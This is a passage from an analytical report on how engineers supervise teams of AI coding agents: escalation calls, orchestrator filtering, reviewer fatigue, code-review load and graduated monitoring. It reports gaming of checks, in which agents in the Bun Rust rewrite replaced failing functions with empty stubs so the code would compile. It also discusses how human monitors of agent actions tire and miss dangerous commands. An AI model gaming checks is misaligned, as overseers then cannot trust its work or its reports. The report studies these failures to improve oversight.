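The reasons for stopping are still useful to know because they call for different remedies. A worker that needs test results should get a tool that fetches them, and one that needs credentials should start with the narrow access its task requires. An automated approver can handle many of the requests for approval. Together these three reasons account for 44 per cent of the stops. The choices between approaches are harder to judge without seeing them, because some depend on what the user wants and others are technical matters the agent could settle alone.

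### Whether every call is a defect

Some builders of agents would go further and try to eliminate nearly all calls. *Human Intervention is a Failure Signal*, the manifesto of the multi-agent coding system Oh My OpenCode, compares a developer who steps in to a driver who has to take the wheel of a self-driving car. It argues that if a person keeps correcting obvious mistakes or repeating the same requirement, the system has failed, and that calling this collaboration hides the failure.

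For that kind of intervention they are right, and there is some evidence that it can decline without loss. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. (Claude did the grading here too.)

But the comparison with driving leaves out the passenger, who still has to say where to go. One task that Trinh and colleagues built is to count the "quick pit stops" in a set of motor races, with no definition of "quick". Even a perfect programmer could not complete it, because the definition exists only in somebody's head. The invented team's question about the short account is similar. An engineer who answers it is making a product decision that the team forgot to make, not repairing the agent's work.

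The manifesto partly concedes this. One of its two ways of working begins with an agent interviewing the user, and it allows escalation to the user "only when truly needed". An interview before work begins is a good idea, especially if the agent has explored the code first. The fall from 61 to 11 per cent in the test by Trinh and colleagues suggests how much an interview based only on the request would miss.

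OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that even inside the company, which builds these agents, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention over the previous six months. An automated classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. OpenAI doesn't report how many of the interventions were necessary, or how many settled a goal and how many corrected a mistake, so both sides could cite the figure.

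Counting calls as defects also creates a bad incentive. A team can reach zero calls by telling its agents never to ask, but the agents will then guess instead. It is better to record the reason for each call and reduce the avoidable ones.

The cost rule can help separate questions that justify a call from those that don't. A six-minute call costs $10 of an engineer's time. Suppose a worker would guess wrong half the time about the short account, and changing the behaviour after release would cost $3,000. The call would then save $1,500 on average. If the worker is equally unsure how to word an entry in an internal log, which costs $10 to change, a call would save only $5, so the worker should guess and write down what it chose.

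### Directly, or through the orchestrator

In some systems a worker can't choose whether to take a question to the person or to another agent. According to Anthropic's documentation for developers who build on Claude, an agent started by another agent can't use the tool for asking the user questions. It has to report to the agent above it, which decides whether to ask. In Claude Code's experimental agent teams, Anthropic says, a worker's permission requests appear in the lead agent's session for the person to answer, and no agent can consent on the person's behalf. The person can also open any worker's session and write to it directly. But Claude Code approves the workers' plans without review by the lead agent or the person. In WorkBuddy, another agent product, the lead agent reviews its workers' plans and can send them back with comments.

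An orchestrator that filters calls can save a lot of the engineers' attention. Suppose the invented team's workers raise 40 questions a day. The orchestrator settles 30 because the plan already answers them, several workers have asked the same thing, or they are too small to matter. It passes the other 10 to the engineers. This filtering saves them 180 minutes a day, worth $300.

If the orchestrator gets one in 20 of those questions wrong, it makes 1.5 wrong decisions a day that nobody sees. The filter still saves money if a wrong answer costs less than $200 on average. Most will cost far less, but a wrong answer about when money leaves an account could cost far more.

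The errors are also unlikely to be random, because many of the workers' doubts will be about the plan, which the orchestrator wrote. If it misread the request, it will probably misread the worker's question in the same way and reply that the plan is correct. The worker then carries on, and the engineer sees no sign of a problem. Summaries can also leave out the important part of a report. "Two workers had minor date problems" might accurately summarize two reports that, read side by side, would show an engineer that the team is about to send payments a day early.

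Jarmak (2026) observes in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that neither the agent nor the reviewer inspects all of a large codebase, so the reviewer will lack the evidence she needs unless the surrounding system records it. The invented team should therefore keep every question in the worker's own words, with the orchestrator's answer. In about the time one call takes, an engineer can read three of each day's 30 settled questions, chosen at random. Over 20 working days she would read 60 of 600 and find about three of the 30 wrong answers among the 600. Finding three would not be enough to repair the damage, but it would show her that the filter makes mistakes and what kind they are.

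Sampling is too slow for the most serious cases. A worker should be able to call a person directly, without the orchestrator's agreement, if it sees possible harm to customers' money or data, or if its task contradicts the original request. The list of reasons for calling directly should stay short, because if workers could do so about anything, nothing would filter their calls.

### Who receives the call, and what happens if nobody answers

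A call should go to one person. If it goes to all four engineers, each can reasonably assume another will answer. The engineer who owns the feature is the natural person to decide what customers should get, but she may know nothing about a broken test server.

If a team doesn't decide what happens when a call goes unanswered, its workers may stop. In software built on Claude, a request for a person's input can stay pending indefinitely, and the agent does nothing until an answer arrives. Developers can instead save the session, let the program exit and resume later, and they can also send the request to a phone or chat channel, but they have to set this up themselves.

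The safest rule is that silence should never authorise anything the team can't undo. For the invented team, this could mean:

| Kind of call | Who receives it | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| What customers should get | The feature's owner, then an engineer who has read the plan | After four hours, the worker builds the stated default; the release waits for an answer |
| Permission for an action that is hard to undo | The component's owner, then the engineer on duty | The action doesn't run |
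| A worker without access or working tools | The engineer on duty | The worker saves what it has done and stops |
| Possible harm to customers' money or data | The engineer on duty, by phone, then a second engineer | After ten minutes, the system halts the affected job |

Letting work continue on a default keeps 30 workers from waiting on one question. But if engineers regularly let the four hours run out, they are in effect settling questions by default. Either the questions didn't need a call or the engineers are getting too many calls, and the team should find out which.

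### What the agent should send

An engineer won't answer an agent's question in six minutes if she has to read the agent's whole history first. Messy Progress recommends that the agent prepare the decision as a good employee would for a senior manager, by setting out the realistic options, their trade-offs, the relevant evidence and how easily the team could recover from a wrong choice.

In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, a language model rated 3,149 of the agents' requests for help. Nearly all of them fully described the blocker and the help the agent needed, but 36 per cent left out part of the agent's own progress, such as what it had changed and whether it had tested the changes. The model rated 74 per cent of the requests good enough to act on immediately, but no engineer tried to act on them. The rater was also one of the models under test, although it couldn't see which model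 had written each request. In any case, a form with a field for progress is easy to add and makes the omission obvious.

A good request about the short account might look like this:

| Field | What the worker writes |
|---|---|
| Decision needed | What should the nightly job do if the account is short of money on the day? |
| Why a person must decide | The request and the plan don't cover it, and customers will notice the difference |
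| Options | (a) Cancel the payment and tell the customer. (b) Try again each morning for three days, which may save a rent payment but could take money the customer has since set aside for something else |
| Evidence | Recurring payments try once more and then cancel; link to that code and to the customer terms |
| What can be undone | Either choice, until tomorrow's release at 4 p.m.; after that, not a payment already sent |
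| Progress | The job works and passes its tests for accounts with enough money; this case is not written yet |
| Default | At 2 p.m. today the worker builds (a), which moves no money; the release still waits for an answer |

The engineer should also be able to reject both options. Claude's question tool offers two to four answers, and Anthropic advises developers to add a free-text field because the choices won't always cover what users want. In this example the best answer may be to ask the customer when she schedules the payment, which neither option allows.

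### A model of a tired reviewer

Good requests make each call quicker, but the quality of the answers may also depend on how many have come before. Turan models this with a formula in which r is the chance that a reviewer judges an action correctly, load is the number of reviews so far, and C is the number she can do before she tires:

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − C))

With C set to 25, she is perfectly reliable for the first 25 reviews, and her reliability r falls by two percentage points with each review after that. At the 50th review, r is 1 − 0.02 × 25 = 0.5. From the 65th onward, r stays at 0.2, so she catches one dangerous action in five.

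Turan ran this simulated reviewer on the same 125 agent actions he used to measure disagreement. A language model gave each action a risk score. Actions above a threshold went to the reviewer, and the rest went ahead. When 64 per cent of the actions went to the reviewer, 42 per cent of the dangerous ones got through. When every action went to the reviewer, 57 per cent of the dangerous ones got through.

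Reviewing only some actions can let less danger through than reviewing all of them, because each review makes the reviewer less reliable for later ones. An action that skips review always goes ahead, and even an exhausted reviewer stops some dangerous actions. But when she reviews everything, harmless actions use up attention she needs for dangerous ones, and she makes 61 of the 125 reviews at the lowest reliability. The best share of actions to review depended on her capacity, C. With C at 50, it was 72 per cent, and 22 per cent of the danger got through, compared with 39 per cent under full review.

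However, Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people. The data set is also small, one author labelled it, and two thirds of its actions count as dangerous, far more than in normal work. Assuming that reviewers start out perfect is optimistic too, given that Anthropic's testers stopped only about 17 per cent of dangerous commands even early in a session. The formula has no term for recovery, so breaks have no effect. The model shows how more review could make a system less safe if people tire in roughly this way, but it doesn't establish that 64 per cent is the right share or that 25 reviews is a person's limit.

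It is also unclear how many of Turan's quick approvals equal one six-minute call. For the invented team, time is a firmer limit than fatigue because the engineers can measure it.

### The invented team's 480 minutes

The engineers budget 30 minutes for each plan, 15 to read it and 15 to settle its open choices and check the corrected version. A release takes 20 minutes and a call six. Code review gets the rest:

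| Work | Minutes with 10 calls | Minutes with 40 calls |
|---|---|---|
| 6 plans at 30 minutes | 180 | 180 |
| 3 releases at 20 minutes | 60 | 60 |
| Calls at 6 minutes | 60 | 240 |
| Left for code review | 180 | 0 |

With 10 calls, the engineers have 180 minutes left to review 60 pull requests, or 150 minutes on a day when they must also approve a production migration. With 40 calls, they have no time left for review. They could protect review time by answering each call in 90 seconds, but then they would be guessing in place of the agents. They could stop reading plans, which would free the 180 minutes they need, but agents working from unread plans would soon make more calls.

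Trouble starts well before 40 if one engineer on duty takes all the calls, because calls arrive in bunches. Suppose she spends her whole two hours on them. If calls arrive at random and vary in length, a standard approximation for the average wait before she starts on one is

wait = s × u / (1 − u)

where s is the average length of a call and u is the share of her time that calls fill. Ten calls fill half of her two hours, and the average wait is six minutes. Eighteen calls fill nine tenths of it, and the wait rises to 54 minutes. The formula describes a queue that runs for much longer than two hours, so the second figure is only indicative, but it shows why a team shouldn't plan to keep the person on duty fully busy.

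The invented team could therefore set an alarm at 15 calls a day, which still leaves 150 minutes for code review. When the alarm goes off, the orchestrator stops assigning new tasks and an engineer looks for a common cause. If most of the calls come from one feature, its plan is probably wrong, and correcting it may answer them all. If workers keep asking for the same access or about the same convention, an engineer can change the set-up or write a rule. Messy Progress similarly recommends that any code review comment a person has to make twice should become an automated check.

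Sometimes the calls will have no common cause and will be good questions about 15 different things. The team is then running more agents than four engineers can supervise in two hours a day each, and it should run fewer agents or give the engineers more time.

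## Reviewing code before it is merged and released

When one of the invented team's pull requests arrives, an engineer has already approved the plan behind it and an automated approver has checked the worker's riskier actions, but nobody has judged the finished code. An engineer needs about 20 minutes to read an average pull request properly, so reading all 60 of the day's pull requests would take 1,200 minutes. After plans, releases and calls, the team has 180 minutes left for code review, enough to read nine properly.

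### Four ways to close the gap

The team could slow its agents down until people can keep up. Fewer tasks would also mean fewer plans to read and fewer calls to answer, so the four engineers could read about 17 pull requests a day in full. The team would lose more than two thirds of its output.

The orchestrator could also make each pull request smaller. Halving the size gives 120 pull requests at ten minutes each, which saves no review time by itself. But the orchestrator can then put the 30 lines that send money in one pull request and the 300 lines that draw the cancellation screen in another, so an engineer can read the 30 carefully.

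Leaving some changes entirely to tests and reviewer agents saves the most time. It is only as safe as those checks, and someone has to decide correctly which changes can skip human review.

Finally, an engineer could review what the software does instead of reading the code. She might spend eight minutes per feature scheduling and cancelling payments on a test system and looking through the list of cases the tests cover. A feature consists of about ten pull requests, so this takes less than a minute per pull request. But she will find faults only in the cases she thinks of, and she won't notice if the code will be hard to change later.

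### What happened to review when output doubled

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, slightly more than double.

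AI probably caused only part of that rise. The study's main estimate was 1.46 times, based on comparing each developer's output before and after they started using AI and adjusting for changes that affected everyone in the same month. That figure is still uncertain because developers chose when to start.

Review changed at least as much as output:

| Share of pull requests | Before the rise | By April 2026 |
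|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A person wrote at least one comment | 39% | 21% |
| A person approved it without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI tool reviewed it | 19% | 84% |
| It was eventually merged | 91% | 85% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times, so the percentages understate the change. Multiplying the percentages by the growth in pull requests suggests that the number no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The number that received a written comment rose by about two thirds, so people were reviewing more than before but not keeping up with the growth.

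Yet the share of pull requests that reverted earlier ones fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems fair. It is weaker evidence that quality held up, because reverts don't capture unnoticed faults or code that has become harder to maintain. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, and the researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes were for old bugs or new ones.

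They call their estimates an upper bound because conditions at the company were very favourable for AI, with no limit on spending for AI tools and many new repositories, where most of the gain occurred. But the bound applies only to output. A company with older code could gain less output and still put just as much strain on its reviewers.

The pattern in open-source software is similar, though less uniform. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 repositories belonging to AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those that did. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for it. Among contributors the paper calls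 "fleet operators", the rate was already only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before agents were in use, and later fell below 30 per cent.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people made with AI closed without explicit review. Contributors who did not own the code they were changing got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members. Worker agents in a hierarchy may also get too little scrutiny, since they never own the code they change.

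### Why faster drafting can lengthen the queue

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a mathematical model to explain how a team can write code faster and still finish later. They treat the team's attention as one queue. A person who does a task by hand takes a fairly predictable time. With AI, the draft costs almost no human time, but a reviewer spends r minutes checking it, and the chance that an error gets past her is

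p(r) = p∞ + (p0 − p∞) × e^(−κr)

Here p0 is the chance that an error escapes with no review, p∞ is the chance that remains however long the reviewer looks, and κ is how quickly she finds errors. She catches fewer errors with each extra minute. If an error escapes, the task comes back later and needs R more minutes of human work. Most tasks therefore take only the r minutes of review, and a few take r + R.

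Those few matter because a long repair delays everything behind it. For tasks that arrive at random, a standard result in queueing theory gives the average wait before anyone starts on a task:

wait = (tasks per minute × average of the squared task time) / (2 × (1 − share of time busy))

Squaring the time gives a lot of weight to rare, very long tasks. Suppose one engineer receives a task every 100 minutes on average. Doing a task by hand takes her 60 minutes, give or take 30. An AI draft has a 20 per cent chance of containing a serious error. Twenty minutes of review reduces that chance to 5 per cent, and no amount of review reduces it below 2 per cent. Each error that review misses takes ten hours to repair.

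| Method | Errors that escape | Average attention per task | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | included in the time | 60 minutes | 56 minutes |
| AI draft, 10-minute review | 9% | 66 minutes | 514 minutes |
| AI draft, 20-minute review | 5% | 50 minutes | 196 minutes |
| AI draft, 40-minute review | 2.5% | 55 minutes | 131 minutes |
| AI draft, 60-minute review | 2% | 73 minutes | 229 minutes |

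With a 20-minute review, AI reduces the average attention per task from 60 minutes to 50 but more than triples the average wait. Bartolucci and Vivo call this divergence the "variance wedge", and a manager who measured only attention would miss it. Reviewing for 40 minutes shortens the wait by preventing more of the ten-hour repairs. Reviewing for an hour lengthens it again, because the extra review time holds up the queue and catches hardly any more errors.

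AI helps more when the engineer is already close to overload. If a task arrives every 62 minutes, the wait falls from about 19 hours by hand to about 14 hours with AI and a 20-minute review.

The model also predicts that a sensible reviewer will check fewer drafts, and less thoroughly, as the queue grows, because each minute of review delays more work. This fits what happened at the company He and colleagues studied, where a growing share of human reviews were approvals without comments. If the growing queue is the reason, telling reviewers to be more careful won't help much, and the team has to limit how much work reaches them.

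Still, the wedge depends on repairs that take people a lot of time. Reverts did not become more common at that company, so there is no clear sign that such repairs rose sharply. In a hierarchy, worker agents might also do most of the repair work. But an agent can't do much about a payment that has gone out twice, because a person has to recover the money and talk to the customer.

### Whether a person must approve every merge

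*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) proposes ending mandatory human review for most changes. Monperrus argues that agents can serve every purpose of code review at lower cost. He also argues that human review of agent-written code creates a bottleneck, and that it gives a false sense of safety because reviewers end up approving whatever looks plausible. Agents would approve ordinary features, bug fixes and library updates, while people would still approve high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture, and regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable.

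*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes more extreme positions on both sides. The software company StrongDM tells its agents that people must not review code. Guidelines from OWASP, a software security foundation, and Debian, a Linux operating system, require human review of every pull request for reasons of security and responsibility.

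Monperrus presents no new data, and much of the evidence he cites is about writing code rather than reviewing it. By late 2025, for example, the best agents could resolve more than 70 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real reported software problems. But an agent that can fix a reported bug may still overlook an unreported one. Monperrus also cites studies in which AI reviewers wrote comments about as good as people's, but he believes that human reviewers rarely catch deep faults, so matching them is a low standard.

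The belief that people seldom find deep faults is equally a problem for those who want a person to approve every merge. If it is true, requiring people to review everything adds less safety than it appears to, and a reviewer could meet the requirement by approving without comment. Their argument that someone must be responsible for the code is stronger, but a named owner can take that responsibility without reading every line.

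Review also teaches people the code, and an engineer who never reads the code will eventually struggle to judge a plan for changing it. Monperrus expects agents to explain each change when it merges, but his argument is less convincing on this point. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 62 per cent of developers felt that review had become less of an opportunity for mentoring since AI began writing code, and 19 per cent disagreed.

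The most serious technical objection is that a reviewer agent may share the author agent's blind spots, as copies of one model tend to do. Monperrus concedes this and suggests requiring several reviewers, possibly built on different models, to agree.

How much a second reviewer agent helps depends on whether it misses the same faults as the first. If one in 50 of the hypothetical team's pull requests contains a serious fault, there will be 24 such faults in 20 working days. A reviewer agent that catches 80 per cent of them misses about five. A second agent that is equally good and makes unrelated mistakes would leave about one. If the second catches only a fifth of what the first missed, about four remain. The missed faults would have two approvals on record in either case, so the team should note which reviewers passed each fault it discovers later.

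Tests are usually a more independent check because they run the code instead of interpreting its text. They lose that advantage if the worker that misunderstood the request also wrote them.

On this evidence, Monperrus's proposal is more reasonable than his paper's title, and close to the invented team's list of decisions. A payments company that adopts the proposal has to define "high-risk" strictly, because any change outside the definition will merge without a person reading it.

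### How developers ration their attention

Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers, most of them with heavy review loads, at a large multinational software company. They then surveyed 2,590 people there in July and August 2026. Of those who could compare their reviews with those before AI-assisted coding, 71 per cent said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent. In the same group, 56 per cent found it harder to keep up with the volume, while 22 per cent found it easier.

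The researchers asked which ways of allocating attention helped most, then estimated how likely each was to rank first:

| Strategy | Used it | Chance of ranking first |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to examine within a pull request | 57% | 16% |
| Setting aside more time for review | 34% | 16% |
| Reviewing a smaller part of the codebase | 30% | 15% |
| Matching the depth of review to the risk | 36% | 13% |
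| Sorting the queue by importance or by where one can add most | 40% | 11% |
| Deciding at the start whether to review in depth, wait or skip | 41% | 10% |
| Leaving out minor comments | 38% | 10% |
| Doing related reviews together | 21% | 9% |

The order of the strategies in the table means little. If developers had no preference, each strategy would have a 12.5 per cent chance of ranking first, and that value is within the margin of error for all eight. The table is more useful as a list of strategies to try.

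A separate question about workflow changes had a clearer result. Twenty-seven per cent of respondents put self-review by the author before submission among their two most helpful strategies, and 26 per cent chose giving reviewers more context on the author's intentions. Only 3 per cent chose meetings or messages about review culture. The invented team can easily adopt the two popular strategies by having reviewer agents check each pull request before an engineer sees it, and by attaching the original request and the relevant part of the plan.

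Developers who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up, perhaps because overloaded people are more likely to turn to it. Most thought it had improved the quality of their reviews, but 54 per cent said that AI comments missed some important issues at least half the time. These are the opinions of the 9 per cent of invited developers who responded, and Newman and colleagues did not measure whether any strategy catches more faults.

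One interviewee used to read code less rigorously when it came from a colleague whose work was usually sound, but now every pull request needs the scrutiny an intern's would get. A worker agent has no such reputation, so an engineer has to judge risk mainly by what the change can affect.

### A million lines in eleven days

In May 2026 Sumner merged about a million lines of code that he had not read in full. The code rewrote Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, in Rust. Bun has more than 22 million downloads a month, and Anthropic bought it in December 2025. Sumner wanted to move it from the programming language Zig because Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory faults that kept recurring in Bun (Sumner, 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*).

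The old program had 535,496 lines in 1,448 files. Sumner, who created Bun and now works for Anthropic, ran about 50 automated workflows over 11 days, with up to 64 agents at a time. In each workflow, one agent wrote code and at least two others reviewed it. The reviewers saw only the changes and had instructions to assume the changes were wrong. Another agent then applied the corrections. The model use would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year.

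Before the agents wrote any code, he spent three hours working out with Claude how patterns in Zig should look in Rust. He read the resulting guide and tried the process on three files. While the agents worked, he read their output, and when something went wrong he changed the workflow instead of fixing the code by hand. Early on, agents disrupted each other's work with certain version-control commands, so he banned those commands. Later, some agents got the code to compile by replacing failing functions with empty ones, so he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it.

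Before merging, Sumner checked that the reviewer agents were catching differences between the old and new code, and compared much of the code side by side himself. He also confirmed that the tests had run and tried several commands by hand. In Morris's terms, he was on the loop for nearly all of the code, and in the loop for the guide and the merge.

Tests did most of the checking. They were written in TypeScript, so the same tests could run against both versions. The Linux run had 60,624 tests, containing nearly 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner merged the port once the tests passed on every platform, with none skipped or deleted.

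By July the team had found and fixed 19 regressions, which are faults that the old version didn't have. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. For instance, one check in the Zig code ran in every build, but the matching Rust check is removed from release builds, and a step that the development server needed was removed with it. In another case, an agent had left in a limit that its own comment described as temporary, and large projects hit it.

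All of these faults got past the reviewer agents and the tests. That is consistent with shared blind spots, since code that looks right in both languages could easily mislead an author and a reviewer in the same way. But a person comparing the two versions might have missed them too.

In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asks why anyone should trust the tests with a million new lines when they hadn't caught the bugs in the old ones. Kelley leads the Zig project, whose relationship with Bun had broken down, but the question is a good one. The tests showed that the new version behaved like the old one in the cases they covered, and the regressions were in cases they didn't cover. After the merge, Sumner also used 11 rounds of automated security review and continuous fuzzing, which feeds a program generated input to make it fail. The fuzzing led to about 15 more pull requests,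 which people reviewed. The new version also fixes 128 bugs that were present in the last Zig release of Bun.

Sumner merged the new code on 14 May, when he was confident enough to commit to it but not to release it as a finished version. It went first to people who chose to install a preview. Anthropic's Claude Code adopted it on 17 June, which Willison (2026) confirmed in July by finding the names of 563 Rust files inside the program on his own computer. The general release, *Bun 1.4*, followed on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge. The rollout was gradual in a sense, although Claude Code's many users had not opted in to the new code.

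Gergely writes in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that repeating the rewrite takes a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust set of tests, and a willingness to spend heavily on AI. Bun also had an old version that defined what the new one should do. The payments team has no earlier version of scheduled payments to compare against, so its tests can be wrong in the same way as its code. The team could use Sumner's method to move its existing recurring payments to another language, but should be much more cautious about using it for a new feature.

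### A rule for merging

The hypothetical payments team uses a script to sort pull requests by which files they change and what depends on those files, because a worker's description may not reveal the risk. A developer Newman and colleagues interviewed recalled an AI-written fix that solved the intended problem but broke the normal way of viewing mail, which the team noticed only after the merge. Similarly, a small change to a date function shared across the payments system could shift the time treated as midnight for every customer.

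| What the pull request does | What it needs before it merges |
|---|---|
| Changes code that handles payments, customer data or access rights, or code that these depend on | Tests, two reviewer agents, and an engineer who reads all of it |
| Changes a test that counts as proof that a feature works | Tests, two reviewer agents, and an engineer who reads the changed tests |
| Introduces a new design pattern, or draws a serious objection from a reviewer agent | Tests, two reviewer agents, and an engineer who settles that point |
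| Anything else | Tests and two reviewer agents from different model families |

Suppose an average of five pull requests a day need an engineer's review. At 20 minutes each, they take 100 of the 180 minutes. The engineer spends another 50 minutes trying out the six features the agents finish on an average day, and the last 30 approving a production migration or, on days without one, reading a small sample of the changes that merged without human review.

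The cost rule gives a rough guide to which pull requests an engineer should read. A twenty-minute review costs $33 of the engineer's time. If tests and reviewer agents leave a serious fault in one pull request in 250, and the engineer catches half of those, the review is worth its cost when such a fault would cost more than about $16,700. A fault that made a nightly job pay thousands of people twice would easily cost that much, but a misplaced button on the cancellation screen would not.

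When more than five pull requests need an engineer, the extra ones wait. If they are still waiting the next day, the orchestrator stops assigning tasks that touch payments until the engineers have caught up. Otherwise the engineers would have to read faster and would gradually start approving changes without comment. The team should track how often engineers approve these changes without a comment or question. It should also trace later faults to their source. If many come from changes in the last row of the table, the script is sending too few changes to people.

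### A rule for releasing

The conditions for a release should not depend on how the code was merged, because even code that an engineer read closely can fail once customers use it. The invented team requires three things before a release.

**The release is gradual.** Suppose customers schedule 20,000 payments a night and a fault sends one in 1,000 of them twice. If the new job handles 1 per cent of payments on the first night, it processes 200, and the chance that any of them goes out twice is only 18 per cent. At 15 per cent, or 3,000 payments, the chance of seeing at least one duplicate rises to 95 per cent, and the team should expect about three. Releasing the job to everyone at once would produce about 20 duplicates. In general, a team needs to watch about 3n payments to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in n.

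The small first stage catches common faults while few payments are at risk, but catching rarer ones requires a larger second stage. The old and new versions of the job will both run on these nights, so each payment must be assigned to only one of them. Otherwise, the rollout itself could cause double payments.

**Someone has tested the rollback.** Before the release, a worker installs the new version on a copy of the system, processes some test payments, and returns to the old version. The old version must still read the database after the new version has written to it. If it can't, the team should first release a version that can handle both the old and new data formats.

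**A named person may halt the release.** The feature's owner starts the release and decides whether it moves to the next stage. The engineer on duty can halt it at any time without asking her, and software halts it automatically if two payments share the same customer, recipient, amount and scheduled date. Some of those alarms will be false, because a customer may intend to make both payments. A high false alarm rate is acceptable for this check because holding a payment until the morning does much less harm than sending it by mistake. Only the owner can restart the release, and she must first write down what caused the halt.

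## Raising and lowering the level of monitoring over time

Under the invented team's merging rule, about 55 of the day's 60 pull requests merge without an engineer reading them. The team couldn't sensibly start with that rule, because on the first day it has no record of how often those changes are faulty. It has to begin by checking much more, then work out when it can check less and when it should return to checking more.

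### What users do as they gain experience

Many people already relax their monitoring without any plan. In a study published in February 2026, Anthropic compared Claude Code users by how many sessions they had behind them. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval, in which no person approves any action, about 20 per cent of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Interruptions also became more common. Users with around ten sessions interrupted Claude in 5 per cent of turns, and more experienced users in about 9 per cent. (A turn lasts from the moment Claude starts working until it stops.)

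Anthropic explains this as a change in how users monitor the agent. New users approve each action in advance and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. If this explanation is right, experienced users have moved their attention to where it is more useful.

But the user may also have become complacent, and interruptions may have risen for other reasons. An agent that doesn't stop for approval may work longer in each turn, which leaves more time to interrupt it. Under manual approval, she could refuse an action instead of interrupting, so the total number of corrections may not have risen. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks. It also notes that Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some of the shift may be users changing that setting to suit their preferences.

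The heaviest users may also have been unusual from the start. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five or more a day.

There is better evidence of complacency about permission requests. In Anthropic's later experiment, testers caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. Wu and colleagues also cite research showing that people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it. These findings don't rule out Anthropic's explanation. A user who barely reads permission requests loses little by turning them off, and she may still pay close attention to whether the agent is solving the right problem.

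That seems the most likely explanation, but the February data can't confirm it. None of the five most common reasons for interrupting was explicitly to stop something dangerous. Settling the question would require comparing how many harmful actions new and experienced users let through, and Anthropic doesn't report those numbers.

The study also found that on Anthropic's public API, 87 per cent of agents' actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67 per cent on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the classifying model sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Approving every step is less practical when a task has more steps, but those steps are no safer.

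Interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, which is more encouraging because success on the hardest tasks rose over the same months. But the models and the product also changed during that time, so staff may have intervened less because Claude needed less help. The figures also don't show whether staff still stepped in when they should have.

New users may no longer go through the same change. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have started in auto mode unless the user had chosen another default. A team that wants its engineers to begin by checking everything now has to set that up itself.

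*Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (2026) reports that approval mode gave developers a safe way to start, and that they gave it up at their own pace. Letting developers choose when to leave approval mode is a good way to get them to adopt a tool, but a weaker way to decide how much checking a payments system needs, because a developer can become comfortable with an agent long before she has seen enough of its work to know how often it fails.

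### A procedure for relaxing and tightening

The team should relax its checks for only one class of task at a time, because a worker that has updated 300 libraries without a fault has given very little evidence of how it would handle a production migration.

1. **Define the class narrowly.** Its items should be able to fail in similar ways. "New versions of libraries the product already uses" is a usable class, while "maintenance" is not.
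2. **Check every item at first.** The engineer records each result and how long the check took.
3. **State in advance what record will earn less checking.** This includes what counts as a fault. A team that decides later, with a long queue waiting, will be tempted to call an awkward fault an exception.
4. **Have the named owner approve the change.** Agents can report the record but can't act on it.
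5. **State in advance which events restore full checking.** These should include a serious fault, a new model, new tools or permissions, and a new kind of task. Software should restore the checks at once, without waiting for a meeting.

Several recent proposals have a similar structure. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) gives an agent a separate level of autonomy for each skill. The agent first observes, then drafts in isolation, then produces work that a person approves, and finally acts alone under monitoring. It moves up only with evidence and a recorded human authorisation, but moves down automatically. *The Agentic Company OS* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) also attaches trust to individual skills, and keeps the trust levels in files that agents can't change. *Soei* (2026) adds replayed tests, so that agents automatically lose autonomy on a class of task if, for example,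 a model upgrade makes the results worse.

It is sensible to be more cautious about lowering the level of monitoring than about raising it, because lowering it by mistake lets faults reach customers, while raising it by mistake loses the team some engineering time.

There is hardly any evidence yet that these designs pick the right moment to change the level of monitoring. Weber and Taneja, who work for a company called Pheo, ran a pilot with 40 to 60 prompts in each condition and had a language model score the quality of the output. The pilot didn't test the promotion rule. That rule requires the share of outputs needing correction to be lower than it was three evaluation periods earlier, so a skill that never needed correction could never advance. A fixed limit on faults would avoid this problem.

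A low number of corrections can mean either that the agent is competent or that the reviewer has stopped looking. Recorded review times help distinguish the two. If the average check of a library update falls from five minutes to one, the team should doubt that the agent's work is as good as the corrections suggest. A more direct test is to plant faults and count how many the reviewer finds.

### What 300 clean checks show

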